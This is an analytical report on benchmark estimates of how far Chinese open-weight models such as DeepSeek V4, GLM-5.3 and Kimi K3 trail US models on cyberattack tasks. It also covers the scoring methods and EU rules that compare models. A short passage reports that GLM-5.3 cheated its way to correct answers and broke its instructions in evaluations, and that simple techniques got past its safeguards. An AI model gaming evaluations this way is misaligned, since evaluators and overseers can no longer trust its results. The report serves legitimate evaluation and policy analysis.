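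But only two of CAISI's nine benchmarks, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, were held back from the public. The widest gap was on CTF-Archive, which CAISI later described as public. CAISI also ran V4 on only a subset of that benchmark's 285 challenges and estimated the full score statistically.

The harness and token budget matter most on SWE-bench Verified, where models fix real problems in open-source code. DeepSeek gave V4 a command line, a file editor and up to 500 steps, and it scored 80.6%. CAISI used the basic ReAct harness and a budget of 500,000 weighted tokens, half what it allowed on PortBench and CTF-Archive, and V4 scored 74%. Opus 4.6 fell less, from 80.8% in DeepSeek's table to 79% in CAISI's, so its lead over V4 grew from 0.2 points to five.

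The five-point difference could be chance, since CAISI later reported a standard error of 2.8 points for V4's score. Still, DeepSeek had measured 73.6% with V4's reasoning switched off, so the change of setup lowered V4's score about as much as switching off its reasoning did. CAISI published no V4 scores at a larger budget. A tight budget may explain part of the gaps on the other two agent tests, but those gaps are large.

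### From scores to points

CAISI converts all these percentages into one number per model with item response theory, a method designed for exams. The models are the students and the benchmark tasks are the questions. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The probability that a model solves a task is

$$p = \sigma(\theta - \delta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \delta)}}$$

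CAISI uses the one-parameter version of item response theory, in which tasks differ only in difficulty. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI fits the abilities and difficulties that best match the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. The fit estimates each task's difficulty from whichever models attempted it, so two models can share a scale even if they took partly different tests.

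CAISI then rescales ability so that 400 points correspond to a tenfold change in the odds of success. V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260, a difference of 460 points:

$$10^{460/400} \approx 14$$

GPT-5.5's odds of success on any given task are therefore about 14 times V4's. If V4 solves a task half the time (odds of one to one), GPT-5.5 solves it about 93% of the time (odds of 14 to one).

| V4's chance on a task | GPT-5.5's predicted chance | Difference |
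|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61% | 51 points |
| 50% | 93% | 43 points |
| 97% | 99.8% | 3 points |

The last row helps explain the near-tie in mathematics. V4 solves about 97% of those problems, so even a much stronger model could score only about three percentage points higher. The scores would therefore be similar whether or not V4 had caught up in mathematics.

Saturation is only part of the explanation. Opus 4.6 scored 999, about 200 points above V4, but V4 beat it on all three mathematics tests. A single ability score averages performance across domains, so it can't show that a model is ahead in one and far behind in another, and it depends on how the domains are weighted.

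### From points to months

CAISI estimates the lag in months by plotting each model's ability against its release date, then fitting one straight line through the leading American models and another through the leading Chinese ones. A model counts as leading if it beat every earlier model from its own country. The lag is the horizontal distance between the lines, or how long after the American line the Chinese line reaches the same level.

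If V4 was level with GPT-5, and GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher eight months later, the American frontier rose by about 58 points a month. CAISI's margin of error on V4's score is 28 points, or about half a month of progress at that pace. Random error in the scores is therefore far too small to explain the difference between a two-month lag and an eight-month one. A different choice of tests could change the estimate much more, since every 58 points added to V4's score would shorten the lag by a month.

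CAISI gives each of the five domains equal weight, and each benchmark equal weight within its domain. ARC-AGI-2 therefore counts as much as all three mathematics tests together. A plain average of the scores shows how much this matters, although it is much cruder than CAISI's model:

| Weighting | DeepSeek V4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five domains equally | 63 | 71 | 83 |
| Without abstract reasoning | 67 | 73 | 84 |
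| Cyber counts for half | 51 | 61 | 79 |
| Science and mathematics only | 89 | 88 | 93 |

V4 trails Opus 4.6 by eight points when all domains are weighted equally and by ten when cyber counts for half the score. If only science and mathematics count, V4 is slightly ahead. A university choosing a model for physics problems and an agency worried about hacking would both be right to ignore the equal weighting.

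GLM-5.2 shows the same effect, measured in months. CAISI matched it with Opus 4.6, then four months old, on cyber alone, and with GPT-5.2, then six months old, overall. Counting only cyber shortens GLM-5.2's lag by two months but would probably lengthen V4's.

### The case against eight months

Outsiders can't check PortBench. CAISI wrote it, keeps the tasks secret and had not yet published the fuller description it had promised. CAISI can't release the tasks without making the test easier to train for. The best reason to trust the PortBench result anyway is that V4 also fell well behind on CTF-Archive, which is public, and on ARC-AGI-2, which another organisation wrote.

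Testing a closed model on ARC-AGI-2 means sending the questions to its developer's servers, so American companies may have had some exposure to them. *How far behind are open models* notes that any such leak would raise the closed models' scores and exaggerate the gap.

Other estimates of the gap are smaller than CAISI's. *How far behind is open-source AI?* reports that V4 matched Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the general index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, which put it 2.2 months behind. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the best open-weight models in 2026 trailed by an average of four months on its general index. Even on hacking alone, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put V4 and GLM-5.2 only four to seven months behind.

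CAISI's choice of comparator is easiest to criticise in its cost comparison. CAISI excluded American models that did significantly worse than V4 on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with costs from 53% lower to 41% higher. Excluding more expensive models also removed the comparisons in which V4 would look cheapest. Output from Opus 4.6, for example, costs about seven times as much per token as V4's.

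CAISI adopted the rule to compare V4 with a model of similar ability, and GPT-5.4 mini's score of 749 is close to V4's 800. But the comparison does not include GPT-5, which CAISI called V4's equal. CAISI also counted only the tasks that both models solved, which leaves out what each model spent on tasks it failed.

CAISI is part of the US government, which is another reason for doubt, though it isn't obvious which result the government would prefer. It could cite a long lag as evidence that its chip controls are working, or a short one as a reason to tighten them. CAISI also published findings favorable to DeepSeek, including V4's lower costs and its lead over Opus 4.6 in mathematics.

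Its main defence is that it committed to its benchmark suite before seeing the results. It also used the developer's recommended settings and a shared harness, as it later did with GLM-5.2. These choices rule out the most obvious ways to handicap V4.

But committing to a suite in advance doesn't make it representative. A tester who already knows that Chinese models are weak at long agent tasks can commit to a suite full of such tasks. CAISI's suite also changes between reports. By July it had added ExploitBench and no longer listed an abstract-reasoning test on which V4 had one of its worst results. The chart CAISI used to contrast its suite with DeepSeek's shows only benchmarks on which V4 lags, although CAISI's full table includes the rest.

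V4's weakness at hacking and large programming tasks looks real. The eight-month figure is a fair summary of CAISI's five domains together but a poor guide to any one of them. For cyber policy, the 32% on CTF-Archive is more informative, even though it is partly an estimate.

### Z.ai's table for GLM-5.3

In mid-August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had made by training GLM-5.2 further. It said the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks of safety testing. Z.ai's model card gives these cyber results:

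| Model | CyberGym | ExploitBench | ExploitGym, tasks solved in six hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 84.5% | 54.4% | 130 |
| GLM-5.2 | 77.2% | 24.4% | 39 |
| "Fable 5 (w/ fallback)" | 83.8% | 78.0% | 247 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.6% | 76.5% | 293 |

The results in the first column made the news. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported that GLM-5.3 had beaten Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym. It also reported that GLM-5.3 trailed only those two models on ExploitBench, but didn't mention that GLM-5.3 trailed both by more than 20 points.

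CyberGym contains 1,507 flaws that maintainers have already fixed. Epoch AI explains that the model receives a description of a flaw and must write an input that crashes the original program but not the repaired version. A high score therefore shows that a model can reproduce a flaw someone else has described, which is easier than discovering one or using it to take control of a machine.

GLM-5.3's lead of 0.7 points amounts to about ten tasks. Z.ai ran each task once, and chance could move a score like this by nearly two points in either direction. Epoch considers the benchmark essentially saturated, partly because some descriptions are too vague and the prompt doesn't make clear that only the described flaw counts. All eight models in Z.ai's table scored between 77% and 85% on it, while their scores on ExploitBench ranged from 24% to 78%.

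Z.ai's notes on CyberGym cover only GLM-5.3's run, which used Claude Code as its harness, maximum reasoning and no time limit. The notes omit how the rivals were run and which of CyberGym's four difficulty levels Z.ai used. The levels differ in how much information the model gets. In results that noze cites, GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 3.45% at the level with the least information to 17.12% at the level with the most.

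It is unclear which Claude model GLM-5.3 beat. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, attributes the 83.8% to Mythos 5. Z.ai's label, however, refers to Fable 5 with its usual rerouting, which could have lowered the score.

The ExploitBench result suggests that little rerouting took place. Opus 4.8, the fallback model, scored 38.1 on that test at CAISI. Even if Opus did that well on every rerouted task and Fable 5 got full marks on all the others, Fable 5 could have rerouted at most about 35% of the tasks for the combined score to reach 78. Since Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block exploit writing, the score of 78 more likely comes from Mythos 5 or from a version with the filters off.

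ExploitGym shows how a time limit can give models unequal token budgets. Z.ai set limits of two and six hours and adjusted them for each model's typical speed, which was 115 tokens a second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3. Ignoring time spent running tools, two hours gave GLM-5.3 about 830,000 tokens and Kimi K3 about 290,000. GLM-5.3 solved 105 tasks in that time and Kimi K3 solved 36. With six hours, Kimi K3 had about 860,000 tokens and solved 70. GLM-5.3 led by 69 tasks at equal time and by 35 at roughly equal tokens. Equal tokens is the better basis for judging which model is more capable, but equal time is better when an attacker has to exploit a flaw before it is repaired.

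Outside testers agree that GLM-5.3 is a strong model. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported for Anthropic that it can build complete exploits without human help, as Mythos Preview could. Simple techniques that failed against Claude also got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Anthropic gains from a comparison that makes a rival look reckless, but CAISI also called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model in a September assessment that the paper cites.

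Some of GLM-5.3's successes may not be legitimate. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests by the security company Irregular. The model carried out multistage attacks, but it broke its instructions in separate evaluations. Z.ai had tried to prevent cheating on CyberGym by removing the code's change history and restricting internet access.

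### Epoch's index and the missing months

Jaeho Lee and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published two months after Z.ai's announcement, placed GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. They used Epoch's cyber index, which in June combined about fifteen benchmarks into one score, including CyberGym, ExploitBench, ExploitGym and AISI's simulated networks. Most of the fifteen measured how well models write exploits. A tie on CyberGym therefore has limited influence on the index, and GLM-5.3's large deficits on harder tests can outweigh it.

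Epoch also corrects for tasks that no model could solve. It treats 95% as the maximum score on CyberGym and 65% on ExploitGym, where many of the flaws don't allow an attacker to take control. Without the correction, a model near the highest achievable score would seem to have more room to improve than it does.

Epoch has less control over test conditions than CAISI because it collects many of its index's scores from developers' documents and public leaderboards, so harnesses differ between models. The number of attempts also differs between benchmarks. OpenAI's hacking challenges count as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds, while most of the other benchmarks allow one attempt. A developer's generous setup for its own model can therefore still affect Epoch's index.

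Sudden jumps in capability make a lag in months harder to interpret. Epoch estimated in June that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend in exploit writing, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. In a hypothetical example, the best closed model scores 100 in February, its successor scores 140 in April, and an open model scores 135 in August. An analyst could put the open model's lag at just over four months, because it has nearly caught the April model, or at six months, because it has fully matched only the February one.

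Z.ai reported an ExploitBench score of 54.4% for GLM-5.3, close to the 57.2% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview, which was four months old when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. The setups differed, and Z.ai credited GLM-5.3 with any step it completed in any of three rounds of testing, which tends to raise a score. Z.ai's figure for the older GLM-5.2 was also three points above CAISI's. GLM-5.3 leads the newest closed models on CyberGym, but is about four months behind on ExploitBench and six to seven months behind on Epoch's index.

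None of these figures measures how much harm the model could do. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October experiment in which GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. It based them on security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users.

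## Kimi K3 and the open-weight lag in months

Epoch's estimate of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 combines scores from many testers, whereas the UK's AISI estimates the lag from its own tests. Its first published estimate, from July 2026, put the leading open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks. In its unpublished tests of models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. AISI treats the lag as the time defenders have to prepare.

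### Two tests, two lags

AISI gave each model 70 narrow tasks, each testing a single skill such as reverse engineering or web exploitation. The tasks range in difficulty from those for technical people with little security experience (18 tasks) to those for experts with ten years or more (eight tasks). Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

The other test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected database. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), this includes stealing credentials, moving from machine to machine and reverse engineering. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI thinks a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

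| Open-weight model | Test | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | The Last Ones | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

V4's result in the last row is outside AISI's headline range. Sonnet 4.5 came out seven months before V4 and wasn't among the leading cyber models even then.

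GLM-5.2 probably did worse on the network because each step depends on the one before. A model that succeeds at 97% of steps and can't retry finishes a 32-step attack about 38% of the time. At 90% per step, it finishes about 3% of the time. Two models that look similar on single tasks can therefore perform very differently on a long attack. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 through step 11 and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether it lacked a hacking skill needed at that point or couldn't sustain a long plan. AISI considers the longer lag weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks.

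The difference between four months and seven is also smaller than it looks. A lag measured this way can only take values that correspond to the release dates of closed models. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on one test and the previous Opus on the other, which added about two and a half months. The match itself is partly a judgement. Clark, in *Import AI 465*, reads AISI's narrow-task results as placing V4 somewhere between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which would make its lag anywhere from five to eight months. (Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic.)

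AISI says its setup "likely slightly underestimates" the open models because it did no special elicitation for them. An underestimate would make the lag look longer than it is, so defenders would have less time than estimated. AISI judged the effect to be slight but did not measure it, and other testers have seen a change of harness move a score by 20 points or more. V4 also sometimes refused a narrow task, a minor problem that AISI handled by asking again.

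The narrow tasks are also becoming too easy to distinguish the strongest models. AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest ones, even with 2.5 million tokens. The tasks could still show that GLM-5.2 was comparable to models from the previous winter, but an open model that solved nearly all of them would appear to match Mythos Preview even if it was less capable.

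### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. The day after the release, the news site Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But according to Clark, Moonshot itself said that K3 still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

The British and American institutes tested K3 together and published the results on 23 July 2026 as *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*.

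| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The final stage of ExploitBench, the test of attacks on Chrome's V8 engine, is full code execution, where the attacker can run any program. K3 reached that stage on none of the 41 tasks, while the leading US models reached it on an average of 20. Chance can't explain this gap, because zero successes in 41 tries is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 7%, and the US models' rate was 49%.

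K3 completed The Last Ones in one of its ten runs. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that no model had done so before April, when Mythos Preview finished three runs in ten and GPT-5.5 finished two. If the lag is the time between first completions, K3 was little more than three months behind. On ExploitBench, K3 had not caught up with Mythos Preview. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), which introduced the test, reports that Mythos Preview achieved full code execution on 18 of the 41 tasks.

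One success in ten runs is poor evidence of K3's reliability, since the true rate could be below 1% or above 40%. If it is 10%, an attacker who can start again after each failure would have a 90% chance of at least one success in 22 runs. That is harder on real networks than in The Last Ones, which has no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route to the database that its designers built in. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone gives it access.

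### Which American models?

The assessment doesn't name the leading US models or give their number. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, released six days earlier, did name its comparators, so K3's score can be set against theirs:

| Comparator on ExploitBench | Score | K3's shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1 | 6 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 | 9 points |
| Mythos Preview | 57.2 | 25 points |
| Unnamed US models, average | 76.2 | 44 points |

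The shortfalls are approximate because the scores come from two reports, and GLM-5.2's score changed by three points between them. Even so, a reader could describe K3 as slightly behind or very far behind, depending on which row they use.

At least one of the unnamed models must have scored 76% or more, at least 19 points above Mythos Preview. In August, Z.ai's table for GLM-5.3 listed Fable 5 at 78.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 76.5%, so the comparators probably belonged to that newer generation. If so, the assessment compared K3 with models only weeks older. This fairly tests whether K3 had reached the frontier, but it can't give a lag in months, because K3 didn't match any of them.

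The average also hides the spread between the comparators' scores. Two comparators that scored 76% each would have the same average as two that scored 60% and 92%, but K3 would be much closer to one of the second pair. Naming the comparators wouldn't be enough to identify the versions tested, because developers update models without renaming them. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) quotes AISI's finding in May that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six runs out of ten, twice as many as the version it had tested in April.

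As in the GLM-5.2 tests, the US models ran with their system-level safeguards off. This is the right setting for forecasting when an ability will become available without safeguards, but a poor guide to what K3 added for the public that July. In tests that Lee and Brumley published in May, none of eight publicly available models achieved full code execution in the shared harness, though GPT-5.5 did so once in OpenAI's own Codex. K3's zero out of 41 therefore roughly matched what the best public models had achieved two months earlier. K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

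The assessment also gives K3 a score for overall cyber ability, calculated with CAISI's item response method. This score rests on ExploitBench alone because the way K3 was hosted limited the institutes to a few tests. The other models' scores draw on more tasks and more kinds of hacking. UK AISI and CAISI gave K3 a wider margin of error for this reason, but that margin covers luck on the 41 tasks, not the possibility that K3 is better at other kinds of hacking than at attacking V8.

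CAISI's GLM-5.2 report shows how misleading a single benchmark can be. GPT-5.5 trailed Mythos Preview by more than 16 points on ExploitBench but led it by five on capture-the-flag challenges. K3's record is similarly uneven, since Semgrep found it about level with Opus 4.8 at spotting missing access checks. But K3 also fell well short on The Last Ones, a very different test that isn't part of the overall score. It is therefore safe to conclude that K3 is "significantly below" the leading models, although the size of the overall gap remains uncertain.

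### Two official scores for GLM-5.2

CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench in its 17 July report. The joint assessment gave the model 24%, or 24.4% before rounding, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Neither document explains the change.

Luck is a possible but weak explanation. CAISI gave a standard error of 0.9 points for the first score. If the second score was equally precise, a difference of three points would arise by chance only about one time in 50. But the second may have been less precise. The joint assessment lists 41 samples for 41 tasks, which suggests that each task was run once, and a single run would have a larger error than an average of several.

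A change in the setup could easily have caused this. CAISI had rewritten ExploitBench to run in the testing software Inspect, with AutoNudge switched on, a feature that appears to coach the model partway through a task. *ExploitBench* (2026), a blog post about the benchmark, reports that Mythos Preview scored 9.90 out of 16 on the public leaderboard with AutoNudge and 9.55 without it, a difference of about two percentage points. The higher score is 62%, nearly five points above CAISI's result for the same model.

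The scoring rule is another possible explanation. Z.ai's August table also lists GLM-5.2 at 24.4%, and Z.ai scored GLM-5.3 by a generous rule that counted success in any of three rounds. The institutes may have used a similar rule in July, or Z.ai may have copied their number, but the published documents don't show which.

The three-point difference between GLM-5.2's scores in the joint assessment and the earlier report does not change the conclusion that K3 trailed the leading US models, but it matters more for measuring the progress of open models. K3 beat GLM-5.2 by eight points in the joint assessment. Using GLM-5.2's score from the earlier report would make the gain 11 points.

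### Does a token cap penalise K3?

Critics of the assessment objected that K3 uses unusually many tokens, so it may have reached the 100-million-token limit in The Last Ones while still making progress. A more concise model could have got further within the same limit.

The limit is tighter than it sounds because AISI's budgets count total tokens, which seem to include everything the model rereads at each turn. An agent that carries 100,000 tokens of history would use up 100 million in 1,000 turns even if it wrote almost nothing new. AISI's costs support this interpretation. A full run with Opus 4.6 cost about $85, whereas 100 million tokens of fresh input would have cost $500 at Anthropic's prices, so most of the tokens were probably reread text, which Anthropic bills at a discount. CAISI's budgets, by contrast, weight reread text at only 2%.

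AISI's research also suggests that more tokens would have helped. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that scores on The Last Ones and a second simulated network rose by the same amount with each doubling of the token budget and didn't level off. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed The Last Ones on fewer than 30 million tokens, and warns that restricted budgets can make comparisons unequal. K3 solved nearly twice as many ExploitGym tasks when Z.ai gave it six hours instead of two.

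But the US models would have gained from a larger budget too, perhaps more than K3, since newer models make better use of extra tokens. When AISI raised one recent model's budget from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million, the length of task the model could complete 80% of the time rose from about 40 minutes of human working time to four hours. K3 was also new, so removing the cap could have narrowed or widened the gap.

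AISI has checked whether the token cap affected its July estimate of the lag. When it raised the budget for narrow tasks to 50 million tokens and used all 96 tasks in its set, GLM-5.2 and V4 still matched the same closed models. In The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and stalled four steps later, so it doesn't seem to have been short of tokens. Neither result covers K3, which may behave differently.

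ExploitBench is the best evidence against the objection because it limits turns, not tokens. A turn is one round of thinking followed by one use of a tool, and a model gets 300 of them however much it writes in each. Lee and Brumley chose this rule to avoid penalising slow or expensive models, noting that some models got about eight times as many turns as others under ExploitGym's two-hour limit. A turn limit is biased towards models that do a lot in each turn, but that should help a wordy model if anything. K3's gap was still widest on this test. The token cap could account for part of K3's 11.5-step shortfall in The Last Ones, but it can't account for its zero out of 41 on ExploitBench.

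Comparing K3's scores in The Last Ones at 200 and 400 million tokens with the US models' scores at the same budgets would settle the remaining questions. Someone worried about attackers might prefer to compare models at equal cost. By AISI's figures, one run with Opus 4.6 costs $85, which would pay for nearly two runs with GLM-5.2 or 71 with V4. Extra runs help only if the model sometimes succeeds, and K3 was the first of these Chinese models to do so.

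### What Washington took from the tests

On 17 July, before the institutes had published anything, David Sacks, a White House technology adviser, called K3's release "concerning" and used it to argue against regulating American AI companies. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that he cited K3's first place on Frontend Code Arena, a leaderboard for front-end programming. That ranking has little bearing on hacking, and six days later the official tests found K3 far behind in that area.

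People then used the joint assessment to support several different arguments. Shen wrote that it challenged Washington's growing anxiety about Chinese open models. In a letter to the Commerce Department on 13 August, Representative Ro Khanna (2026) cited its finding about K3's weak safeguards as a warning and wrote that Chinese models in general were "potentially only 3-6 months behind" American ones. He wanted CAISI to keep studying how Chinese models manipulate content and objected that it no longer published such results.

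In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, the analyst Chris McGuire said the assessment had concluded that K3 was probably "closer to six months behind" in cyber. The text of the assessment doesn't give the lag in months. McGuire may have estimated it from the chart that plots K3 against the trend for US models, but K3's position on that chart is based only on ExploitBench.

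The administration was meanwhile considering action against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) mentions the K3 result in that context, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation and the result are connected. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so a model distilled from Claude's public answers would be trained on few examples of advanced hacking and could do well on ordinary benchmarks while lagging on exploits. The scores fit this explanation, but they would look the same if Moonshot had put less effort into training K3 to hack.

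### Kimi K3.1 Pro and an older rival

Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro on 24 October 2026 and said it had reduced the model's offensive cyber abilities, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Moonshot published the weights in November. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach the level of Mythos 5. The comparison used three new simulated networks with stronger security than AISI's earlier ones. Either Moonshot's curbs had little effect on this kind of attack, or the model would have done better without them.

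Mythos 5 came out on 9 June, so K3.1 Pro matched it after four and a half months. The lag is about five to six months if it is measured to the release of the weights. This figure is more useful for defenders, because nobody can strip the safeguards from a model before they can download it. Both figures are within the range AISI gave in July, and AISI concludes that the gap has "broadly held".

A June model is a good comparator for measuring the lag. If AISI had tested K3.1 Pro only against the newest closed models and K3.1 Pro had lost, AISI would have learned that the model was behind, but not by how many months.

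The comparator for a claim that open models have caught up has to be the newest closed model, and Mythos 5 was not even Anthropic's best by December. Neither Mythos 5 nor K3.1 Pro completed the hardest of AISI's networks. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, had reported six days earlier that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the most difficult network AISI had built. If that was the same network, the best closed models could already complete an attack that K3.1 Pro did not.

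The danger from open-weight models can increase even if their lag stays the same. In June, Anthropic considered Mythos 5's hacking abilities too risky for general release. By the end of November, anyone with enough computing power could run a model that performed about as well on AISI's new networks, and no company could monitor or withdraw it.

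## Rules that depend on comparing a model with a rival's

The release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November 2026 may have reduced what European rules require of other companies. Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a developer doesn't have to protect a model against theft if the model is less capable than one anyone can download.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) sets out this exemption in its safety and security chapter, which covers the most advanced models. Companies sign the Code voluntarily, as a way to comply with the EU's binding AI Act. As of August 2025, the signatories included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, but not Meta (Campos, 2025, *The EU Code of Practice*).

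### The EU reference-model rule

The Code also lightens some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model.

| Duty | Usual rule | If similarly safe or safer |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Independent outsiders test the model, if the developer can find qualified ones | No outside test needed |
| Access after release | Outside evaluators get free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards | No such access needed |
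| Report to the EU's AI Office | For the most capable models, an update at least every six months | No routine update |
| Public summary of the report | Required where needed to assess or reduce risk | Not required |

The developer must still assess the risks itself and report to the AI Office. The relief from outside testing applies one risk at a time, so a model could qualify on cyberattack risk but not on biological risk. The developer can skip the six-monthly update only if the model qualifies on every risk the developer has identified.

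A reference model must have passed the Code's full risk assessment, with a report to the AI Office. Models that were on the market before the chapter was published on 10 July 2025 are exempt, provided the developer has no reasonable grounds to think their risks are unacceptable.

The developer must also know enough about the reference model's design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the developer's own models, but for another company's model only if the developer has everything it would need to do the full assessment itself, including the parameters. In practice this excludes rivals' closed models, since OpenAI, for example, can't inspect the parameters of a Claude model. Open weights may not be enough either, because METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies, interprets the condition as access to both the weights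 and the training details.

Most comparisons under this rule will therefore be between two models from the same company. Campos gives the example of a developer that trains large, medium and small models together, as Anthropic does with Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. If the developer shows that the largest model is safe and gives the smaller ones similar safeguards, it has little more to do for them.

### Benchmarks and the margin of error

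To qualify, the new model must raise no materially different risk scenario and have no known difference from the reference model that would foreseeably make it more dangerous. It must also score no higher than the reference model, "within a negligible margin of error", on every relevant "light-weight" benchmark.

The Code requires the benchmarks to be at least state of the art but doesn't name them. Copies of the text differ on what the benchmarks should measure. The version in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* calls for tests of both general capabilities and those specific to the risk, but the PDF dated 10 July 2025 doesn't include those words. The difference matters because a general test could miss an advance in hacking. A hacking test can also miss one if it is too easy. A developer that used only CyberGym, where GLM-5.3 narrowly beat GPT-5.6 Sol, could call Sol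 no more capable than GLM-5.3 despite Sol's large lead on ExploitBench.

The Code doesn't put a number on "negligible" or require developers to choose one before testing. Some allowance for chance is unavoidable, because if two models are equally capable, the new one will score higher on about half of the benchmarks by chance. With five independent benchmarks and no ties, it would score at or below the reference model on all five only one time in 32.

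A generous allowance for noise causes the opposite problem. CAISI's standard error for DeepSeek V4 on SWE-bench Verified was 2.8 points, so the difference between two scores with that standard error has a standard error of about four points. A developer that treated a four-point difference as noise could miss a real gain of that size. More runs would reduce the noise, but a developer hoping for a tie has little reason to pay for them.

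Under the Code, developers may disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk, but they must build in "a sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error and gaps in their knowledge of the reference model. Small gains can accumulate if each new model becomes the reference for the next.

### Who runs the test, and who checks it

The developer runs the comparison and benefits if its new model scores low. Samwald and colleagues anticipated several ways this could distort the result. The Code requires elicitation at least as good as that of the relevant attackers. Testers need enough engineering support to find refusals that artificially lower a score, and they should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards, if one exists. These standards would expose the refusals that hid the stronger model's ability in the hypothetical 48–48 tie.

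In a comparison under the Code, "model" means a single version of each model, but the Code doesn't specify which version. A developer could try to compare a heavily filtered new version with a lightly filtered old one. The elicitation standard is a good argument against this, but an explicit rule would be better.

The AI Office checks the result. In its report, the developer must justify using the rule, explain how it ran and scored its evaluations, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, since 2 August 2026 the office has been able to request access to a model, restrict or recall it, and fine its developer up to 3% of global turnover. The office prefers to start with technical discussions.

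A successful claim removes the requirement for outside evaluators, which is a weakness because they would be well placed to notice if the claim was wrong. The AI Office then depends on the developer's account unless it runs its own tests. If a reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or take on all the duties it had avoided.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, includes the rule that a model's report needs no update if the model is similarly safe or safer. The framework's summary omits the requirement that this be true for every identified risk, but it cites the relevant appendix of the Code.

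### The exemption for weaker models

The exemption from protecting a model against theft depends on comparing it with other companies' models, and its conditions are much looser. The developer needs only one more capable open-weight model. The Code doesn't require a particular benchmark, a safety margin or detailed knowledge of the other model.

The reasoning is sensible, since a thief gains little from stealing a model when a better one is free. But "better" is hard to define when models have uneven abilities. K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks, which don't test ability in biology. If a closed model were worse than K3.1 Pro at hacking but better at planning work with a pathogen, its theft would still matter. The safest reading is that the open model must be ahead on every dangerous capability, but the Code doesn't state this.

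The exemption also covers more models as open models improve. If open models trail closed ones by about six months, the requirement to protect a closed model could end about six months after its release. A developer that wanted to stop paying for security sooner would have a reason to test the open model in an excellent harness and its own model in a poor one.

### What companies promise

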